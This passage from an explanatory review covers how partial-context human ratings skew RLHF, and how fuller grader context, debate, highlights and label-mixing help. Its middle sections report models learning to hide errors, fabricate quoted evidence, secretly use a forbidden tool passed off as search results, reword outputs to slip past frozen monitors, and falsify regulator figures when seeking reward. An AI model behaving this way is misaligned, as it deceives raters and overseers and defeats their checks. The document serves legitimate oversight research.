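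When installing CUDA has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers, but no value of h makes that policy look best to the rater. A suspicious rater (h = 0.9) takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours attempting CUDA, which will probably fail, because the log will then show that the agent hid nothing. This effect is called overjustification. To a completely trusting rater (h = 0), hiding looks worth 2 points and stopping only 1.

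### When a needless log pays

In the second example, an agent has installed Python and can now install another package, NumPy. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a successful install logs nothing. A verbose option confirms success but produces a long log that the rater would rather not have. Success earns 5 points, or 4 with the long log, and failure loses 1 point. If the install has a 50% chance of success, a quiet attempt averages 2 points, a verbose attempt averages 1.5, and skipping NumPy scores 0.

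A silent log now means either that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent skipped it. A suspicious rater who puts the chance of a quiet success at 10% values the silent log at 0.5 points. The quiet attempt then looks worth −0.25, skipping looks worth 0.5, and the verbose attempt looks worth its true 1.5. Training therefore favours the verbose log, although the rater would have preferred a quiet installation.

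A trusting rater, by contrast, gives the agent credit for work it never did. If the rater puts the chance of a quiet success at 90%, skipping NumPy looks worth 4.5 points, more than either attempt. Skipping becomes a better choice than verbose logs when that estimate reaches 30%. A quiet attempt is never the best option, because skipping produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

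Real raters may lean toward trust, since crowdworkers who couldn't see the earlier conversation tended to be lenient. If so, hidden failures and unearned credit are the more likely results of training on their ratings.

### Can better-informed raters or better models of them help?

Raters who knew the policy perfectly wouldn't be fooled. Suppose a rater knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors hidden. The rater can then infer from a silent log that the installation failed, so h is 1, and the policy's apparent value falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues prove this in general for a rater who knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly about probabilities. Such a rater could give the right average score without looking at any output. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because the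 policy keeps changing while raters' beliefs about it lag behind.

A more practical idea is to keep the rating process as it is and correct for the rater's beliefs. If the developer knows the rater's belief, B, they can look for a return function that would explain the rater's choices given B. Sometimes many functions fit, and sometimes only one does, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

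In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discarded errors, so the rater's choices determine only an average of the values of the two kinds of success. A reward model could greatly overrate success with hidden errors, underrate success without them to compensate, and still match every choice. In the NumPy example, the other comparisons determine the values completely.

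Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater and r = 1:

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Errors visible |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries CUDA, errors visible | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
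| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The correction worked in three of four cases. The researchers attributed the result in the second row to luck, because the choices there don't determine the return function either.

Using this approach on real ratings would require knowing what each rater infers from what they see, which differs from person to person. When the raters' choices determine the return function, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the result. If several functions fit the choices, some can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further, but its guarantee holds only if the developer's model covers what the rater actually believes.

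The examples are tiny, which is the obvious objection to these results. The agents take three steps and choose among a handful of actions, and the raters are equations. Lang and colleagues kept the examples small to isolate the cause. Their simulations matched the predicted thresholds in all but four settings, but that mostly confirms the algebra. The theorem doesn't show how large the errors will be in practice, or whether real training comes close to the policy that is optimal for the ratings.

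They reply that their assumptions make the rater more capable than real people, who don't calculate expected values. They also describe a case in which the agent learns the wrong behaviour however raters answer the comparisons. Two outcomes look identical, and the action that leads to the better one occasionally ends in a third, visibly different outcome. If raters favour the shared appearance, the agent takes the action that always produces it, which leads to the worse of the two outcomes. If they favour the third outcome, the agent aims for that. Raters also lack information in practice. ChatGPT users were rating replies without seeing the web pages behind them, under a privacy policy that let OpenAI train on their feedback.

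Giving raters the whole context would solve this problem but not all the others with their ratings. *RLHS* (2025) deals with users who misjudge the consequences of an answer, such as a customer who is pleased with a return date and discovers in September that it was wrong.

### Raters with the passage and three minutes to read it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training with real raters. The models were small and are now old. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs.

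The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. The programming model received a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, and ten students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes with a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Reading all of it in that time would require about five times the normal reading speed, so in practice they read only part of it. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs.

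| | Questions, argument-based reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly unearned. The raters put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes both times, and the students ran slightly more tests on the programs written after training. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics presented as quotations from the passage, and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

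In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that both question-answering reward models had scored the arguments without the passage, so these models could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained had little more information, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough to determine the answer. In the reruns, the model came to give one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

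Chandna and colleagues consider these bugs that make the setup unrealistic. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design and reflected how people rate in practice, although the paper doesn't mention this. Either way, the study comes closer to showing what happens when the model and its grader both lack the information they need, and people who have the passage but little time then judge the results. It doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does when the model and grader have that information.

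Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the whole passage to both the model and its grader. They also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The passages clearly made a large difference, but their absence can't fully explain the original result, because even without them, accuracy in the rerun no longer fell as the reward rose. The rerun also changed the model's and the grader's access to the passage together. To isolate the effect of what the grader sees, a study would have to give the model the whole passage every time and vary only the grader's access. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings.

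### Outcome rewards and hidden tool use

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, build directly on Lang and colleagues' theory. They trained three small open models to answer questions by searching, and also gave them a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. Before training, the models hardly ever used the tool. Afterwards, they used it on nearly every question and sometimes presented its output as ordinary search results.

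The researchers then added a monitor that read the full record, quoted any misconduct it found and explained why the quotation proved it. A separate verifier checked each accusation, and the model lost reward for those the verifier confirmed. Tool use fell to about zero, even when the monitor was smaller than the model it checked.

The monitor needed continued training as well as access to the record. When the researchers froze it, the models still used the forbidden tool on between a quarter and nearly all of the questions. Li and colleagues explain that a model under training keeps trying different wordings, and training reinforces any that get past a fixed monitor. The verifier also needed a simple check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record. Without that check, the verifier accepted about half of the unsound accusations, and the models kept using the tool.

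The researchers planted the shortcut, so the experiment can't show how often models find one in ordinary training. Agents also falsely report success in customer-service tests, but those tests don't show whether training on ratings caused this.

### Graders that see the sources

Several recent training methods give the grader the context. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge sees the user's task, the tool results and the final answer, and gives three verdicts, one of them on faithfulness. An answer that passes all three earns 1.5 points, but one with claims that the tool results don't support can earn no more than zero. If the task requires looking something up and the agent answers without tool evidence, it loses half a point. The kettle assistant would therefore gain nothing by announcing a refund that doesn't appear in its record.

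Other methods give the grader different amounts of information. The reward models in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* score a response using the question and the retrieved text. The judge in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) also reads the model's reasoning and checks its key claims against the cited documents. For long documents, *LongRM* (2025) gives the judge only a few key clues from the text and tells it to rely on nothing else. This gives the judge less to read, but if the clues leave out a supporting passage, training will penalise a faithful claim.

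A grader with the right sources can still teach the wrong lesson. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that the passages supported. Before training, the sentences that one model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was the easiest way to raise the score:

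| Qwen3.5-9B | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct answers (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Rewarded for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

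Each penalty stopped the extra copying but led to shorter answers and more refusals. This failure differs from the ones Lang and colleagues describe, because the grader saw everything but was asked too narrow a question.

Pham and colleagues' solution is to score each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate for sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two LLM judges rated the answers as a whole about the same as those from before training, so the gain was in faithfulness rather than general quality.

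A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more faithful. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) notes that its own training curve shows only that the model is learning to satisfy the reward model, and uses an independent judge to check whether the answers improved.

Training can also make a model's honesty depend on what it believes the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning. The researchers taught some copies that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and taught others the reverse. In one test, the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a report to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on how often the early version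 falsified the figures, but a large effect on the late version. A model trained by graders who check its sources might likewise be less faithful when it expects nobody to check, though this experiment didn't test that.

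## The cost of full context and cheaper substitutes

Full context takes time to read, and an evaluator may also need expertise to understand it or permission to see private information. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of summaries that long. Twenty papers described such evaluation as slow, difficult and expensive, mainly because of the length of the texts.

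Krishna and colleagues' own experiments used science-fiction stories that averaged about 5,200 words. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs about 21 minutes to read one, which costs $5 to $7 at the study's rate of $15 to $20 an hour. The rater only has to read each story once, so the reading cost per claim falls as the number of claims rises. The other texts were biomedical papers, for which the researchers hired people experienced in analysing them. Long sessions also tire raters, who may then skim.

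Whoever runs an LLM judge pays for every token. Checking one *FABLES* summary claim by claim takes roughly 2.9 million tokens, because the judge receives the whole book again with each of about 24 claims. Sending all the claims together would cost far less, but the judge might miss more errors.

### Private conversations and records

The order lookup that shows when the kettle arrived may also contain the customer's name and address, and she may have told the assistant why she was away that week. An agent with access to someone's email or files could draw on much more sensitive material. Showing a rater the full context lets a stranger read all of this, which a company's privacy terms may not allow.

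Removing personal details helps if the rater doesn't need them to check the assistant's claims. With placeholders for the name and address, a rater could still check all three claims about the kettle. If the software also removed dates, the rater couldn't check the delivery claim. Each person also needs their own placeholder, used consistently, so that the rater can tell when the assistant has confused the customer with her neighbour.

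A company could instead use only conversations whose users agreed to a review. But people who ask about an illness or a debt are probably less likely to agree, so the results may not apply to the conversations where errors matter most. An LLM judge can replace the human reader, but whoever runs the judge still receives the data, and checking the judge's accuracy requires human labels. Conversations with simulated customers avoid the privacy problem but may be tidier than real ones.

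### Rating clauses, and rating only half of them

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of rating the same 120 summaries, with three raters per summary. In one, raters gave each summary a single faithfulness score. In the other, they labelled each clause as faithful or not, and the score was the share of faithful clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale.

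| Summaries of | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging, which partly cancels out errors on individual clauses, whereas a single overall score also depends on how each rater uses the scale. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study, so the raters may have differed in other ways. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

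A smaller spread means raters are more consistent, but they can still be consistently wrong, as the short-story raters often were. Clause labels at least show where a rater thinks the error is, so someone else can check it.

To see whether raters could do less work, Krishna and colleagues recalculated the scores from a random half of each rater's labels. The ranking of the summaries stayed close to the original, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means the same order). The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. That would take the average spread from 7.8 to between 10 and 11, still below the 14.0 for whole-summary scores. On the biomedical papers, rating 30% of the clauses or fewer was less consistent than giving one overall score.

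Rating half the clauses saves less than half the time, because the rater still has to read the source. If reading takes 21 minutes and each of 20 clauses takes another 40 seconds, rating only 10 cuts the total from about 34 minutes to 28.

Partial rating is also a poor way to approve an individual summary, because if only one clause is unfaithful, a random half will leave it out half the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their method might miss problems in summaries with very few errors, but the systems they tested made many. Current models make fewer, so partial rating is now better suited to estimating a model's average error rate over many summaries than to deciding which summaries to publish.

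### Highlighting the relevant passages

Highlighting the relevant part of the source might help raters work faster. Krishna and colleagues tested this with 100 clauses from human-written story summaries, half of which they had made false by changing a name or adding a negation. They compared median times for raters who saw the story with no highlights, automatic highlights, or highlights the researchers had picked by hand.

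| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (kappa) | Seconds per clause | Seconds per clause, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Picked by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Hand-picked highlights nearly halved the time raters took to judge the first five clauses but made no difference overall. Krishna and colleagues think this is because raters get to know the story as they go. At these rates, even ideal highlights would save less than five minutes a story, and someone has to spend time picking them.

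Raters were already right 93% of the time about these fairly simple errors, so accuracy had little room to improve. The test can't rule out that highlights help with subtler errors. Asked about their experience with model-written summaries, five raters said highlights were most useful when a summary was mostly correct and close to the wording of the source. Three said the highlights alone weren't enough to judge by, and the other two said they sometimes were for the stories.

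The highlights were least useful for unfaithful claims, which often have no matching passage to highlight. A rater who finds nothing relevant in the highlighted sentences has to search the rest of the document before rejecting the claim. Even for faithful claims, the best of eight automatic methods put the right sentence among its top three only 61% of the time.

Earlier results on short news articles looked more promising. Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019), in *HighRES*, asked ten people to highlight up to 30 important words in each of 50 BBC articles. Other people, with or without the highlights, then rated whether summaries contained all the important information and whether they contained only important information. The researchers concluded that highlights improved raters' agreement on summaries by two automatic systems, with mixed results for summaries by the journalists.

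Disagreement was measured as the spread of the ratings divided by the average rating. Highlights raised the average ratings, which lowers this measure even if the spread stays the same. Multiplying each published disagreement figure by its average rating suggests that the spread itself fell in only one of six comparisons, and only slightly. The highlights did separate the two systems more clearly, widening the gap between them on coverage of important information from 1.8 points out of 100 to 5.5.

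Highlights suited Hardy and colleagues' task much better than they suit faithfulness checks. Their raters were judging importance, and the highlights showed them what ten other people had considered important. The same highlights work for every summary of an article, but a faithfulness check needs different evidence for each claim. Raters can also read a whole BBC article in about two minutes.

### Evidence or explanations

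An AI assistant can find evidence for a rater, or it can give a verdict and explain it. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims, half of them true, that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some workers saw the ten paragraphs that a search of Wikipedia ranked most relevant, and others saw ChatGPT's explanation based on those paragraphs.

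| What people saw | Accuracy | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations took 60% less time than people who read the paragraphs, and were about as accurate. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so readers of its explanations would have done slightly better by copying its verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, they did much worse than people who had seen only the claim. Reading both the explanation and the paragraphs took longer than reading the paragraphs alone and did not significantly improve accuracy.

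Si and colleagues tested factuality, but the same problem would arise when raters check a reply against a source document. If the assistant misreads the returns policy in the same way as the model that wrote the reply, its explanation will make the rater more likely to accept the error. A better assistant would be wrong less often, but people might then check it less.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an AI checker that could search the web. The checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. People did better only on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, judging 71.3% correctly compared with its 60.5%. Sending just those sentences, 15% of the total, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

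The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, accuracy didn't fall. When people also saw the verdict and reasoning, their accuracy rose to 86% if the checker was right but fell significantly if it was wrong. People given the evidence still completed only about 15 ratings an hour.

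The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters were given evidence. The evidence can't explain all of the two-point gain over the earlier 89.3%, because the raters who had it worked in a later round, and some had practised in earlier ones. By the final round, individual raters without any help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to individual raters' scores, and showing them the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. For a team that keeps the same raters, practice may improve accuracy more than an assistant would.

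People seem to value evidence when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's fact-checking verdicts, with the underlying documents one click away. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, and people who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations. A team that wants raters to check a source would therefore do better to show it before any explanation, or without one.

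### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Another substitute is to give the source to two debaters and let the judge see only the parts they quote. In these experiments, each question about a story has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the debaters argue for opposite answers. The judge reads their arguments, along with short quotations that software has checked against the text. For comparison, some judges hear from a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

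Suppose the fourth page of the kettle shop's policy excludes anything that has held water. An adviser who wants the judge to accept the return can quote the 90-day rule accurately and leave out the exclusion, but in a debate the opponent can quote the exclusion.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that seemed most persuasive.

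| Debaters and judges | No help | One adviser | Debate | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, LLM judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Reading the story probably beats debate by more than the small gap in the second row. The 89% for reading comes from different people in an earlier study. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expect people with the text to score higher than 89% on them. For the LLM judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and having the text.

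Judges in Michael and colleagues' study read about 1,000 words per session instead of a story of roughly 5,000, and the quotations in a debate revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Showing judges less text might also help with privacy, since a judge who sees a few lines of a file learns less about its owner, although a single line can reveal something sensitive. The debaters still have to read the whole text, so debate saves money only if they are models. When GPT-4 was the debater, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing from one adviser, which was not a significant difference.

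The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. When judges had a single human adviser, 52% of their mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked evidence they could have used, in 46% of mistakes. Better debaters should overlook less evidence, though they would also be better at defending wrong answers.

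Khan and colleagues found some evidence that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. The single-adviser setup is similar to ordinary RLHF, in which a model tries to satisfy a rater who hears from nobody else. Khan and colleagues selected among sampled arguments and did not train the models to win, so training could give different results.

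Much of the benefit seems to come from the quotations. An LLM judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument helped the debater with the wrong answer. For an LLM judge, a debate works partly as a search of the text by two debaters with opposite aims, and showing the judge only the quotations they found may be better than showing it the whole debate.

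Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that all four of their judge models did best when given the article itself. Without it, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. On mathematics, logic and other questions with no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

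More recent work has mostly moved away from hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above guessing, but the test was hard because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of training rewards, with a judge that sees the problem and the proposed answer. Neither study tests whether today's models can debate a document well enough to replace reading it.

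### Combining cheap labels with full-context ones

To reduce annotation costs, a team can collect many labels from evaluators who see only part of the context, such as one retrieved passage or the user's first request, and correct them with a few labels from evaluators who see the full context. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) sets out the general method, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to human ratings of model output.

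Let p be the cheap label for a claim and y the full-context label, with 1 for unfaithful and 0 for faithful. The team collects cheap labels alone for N claims and both labels for another n claims. The estimated share of unfaithful claims is

mean of p over the N claims + mean of (y − p) over the n claims

Suppose labels made without full context mark 29% of 1,010 claims as unfaithful. On another 110 claims labeled both ways, the full-context labels mark two more as unfaithful, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Adding this correction to the 29% gives an estimate of 30.8%.

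On average, the correction removes bias of any size in the cheap labels if both sets of claims are random samples from the same pool. The people giving the full-context labels also shouldn't see the cheap ones. If the cheap labels influenced them, as GPT-4o's may have influenced the TREC assessors, the correction would be too small.

The price of a poor cheap label is extra noise. The variance of the estimate is

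s_p²/N + s_d²/n

where s_p² is the variance of the cheap labels and s_d² is the variance of the differences, y − p. The first term is easy to shrink because cheap labels are cheap. The second depends on how often the two labels differ.

If full-context labels cost $4 each and cheap labels cost $0.50, a claim with both costs $4.50, and a $1,000 budget buys 250 full-context labels alone. The table compares spending the whole budget that way with the best split between claims that get both labels and claims that get only the cheap one. It assumes that the two labels differ equally often in each direction. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

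| How the team spends $1,000 | 30% of claims unfaithful | 10% of claims unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Full-context labels only | ±5.7 | ±3.7 |
| Mixed, labels differ on 2% of claims | ±3.9 | ±3.2 |
| Mixed, labels differ on 8% of claims | ±5.7 | ±5.0 |

When 30% of claims are unfaithful and the cheap and full-context labels differ on 2% of claims, the best split is about 1,010 claims with a cheap label and 110 with both. Getting the same precision from full-context labels alone would cost about $2,150. If the labels differ on 8% of claims, the team needs about 144 claims with both labels and does no better than it would with full-context labels alone.

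Cheap labels are less useful when unfaithful claims are rare. If 10% of claims are unfaithful, cheap labels that are wrong for 8% of all claims are only slightly more accurate than labeling every claim faithful. In that case, combining cheap and full-context labels gives a worse estimate than spending the whole budget on full-context labels.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the cheap labels by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap labels. In the case with 30% unfaithful claims and 8% disagreement, a weight of about 0.6 narrows the margin from ±5.7 to ±5.0. With 10% unfaithful claims and the same disagreement, no weight gives a narrower margin than buying only full-context labels.

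A team can check how often partial-context and full-context labels agree by labelling perhaps 50 or 100 claims both ways before it commits the rest of the budget. If the partial context leaves out the evidence altogether, as when raters see only the reply, the labels will differ often and the correction will mostly add noise. The method also treats full-context labels as the truth, so any errors that careful readers miss stay in the estimate. It estimates only an average, so the kettle shop can't use it to find out which of its replies were wrong.

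Training needs a label for each example, so correcting the average doesn't help. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to split a labeling budget between correct labels, priced at $1 each, and weak labels from a much smaller model, priced at $0.10 each. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer yes-or-no questions, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

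| Budget | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| $64 or less | Weak labels only |
| $256 to $512 | Mostly weak labels, then some correct ones |
| $1,024 or more | Correct labels only |

When the budget was very small, the model learned more from 640 weak labels than from 64 correct ones. Once the team could afford about a thousand correct labels, weak labels weren't worth buying. Larger models needed fewer examples, which favours buying correct labels over a larger number of weak ones. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on a set of exam questions with the minimum of ten training examples.

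The errors in this experiment's weak labels came from a small model. Raters who lack the context err in a more consistent direction, favouring whatever sounds right, and a model can learn to exploit that. A developer who starts training on such raters' labels may therefore need more full-context labels afterwards than these budgets suggest.
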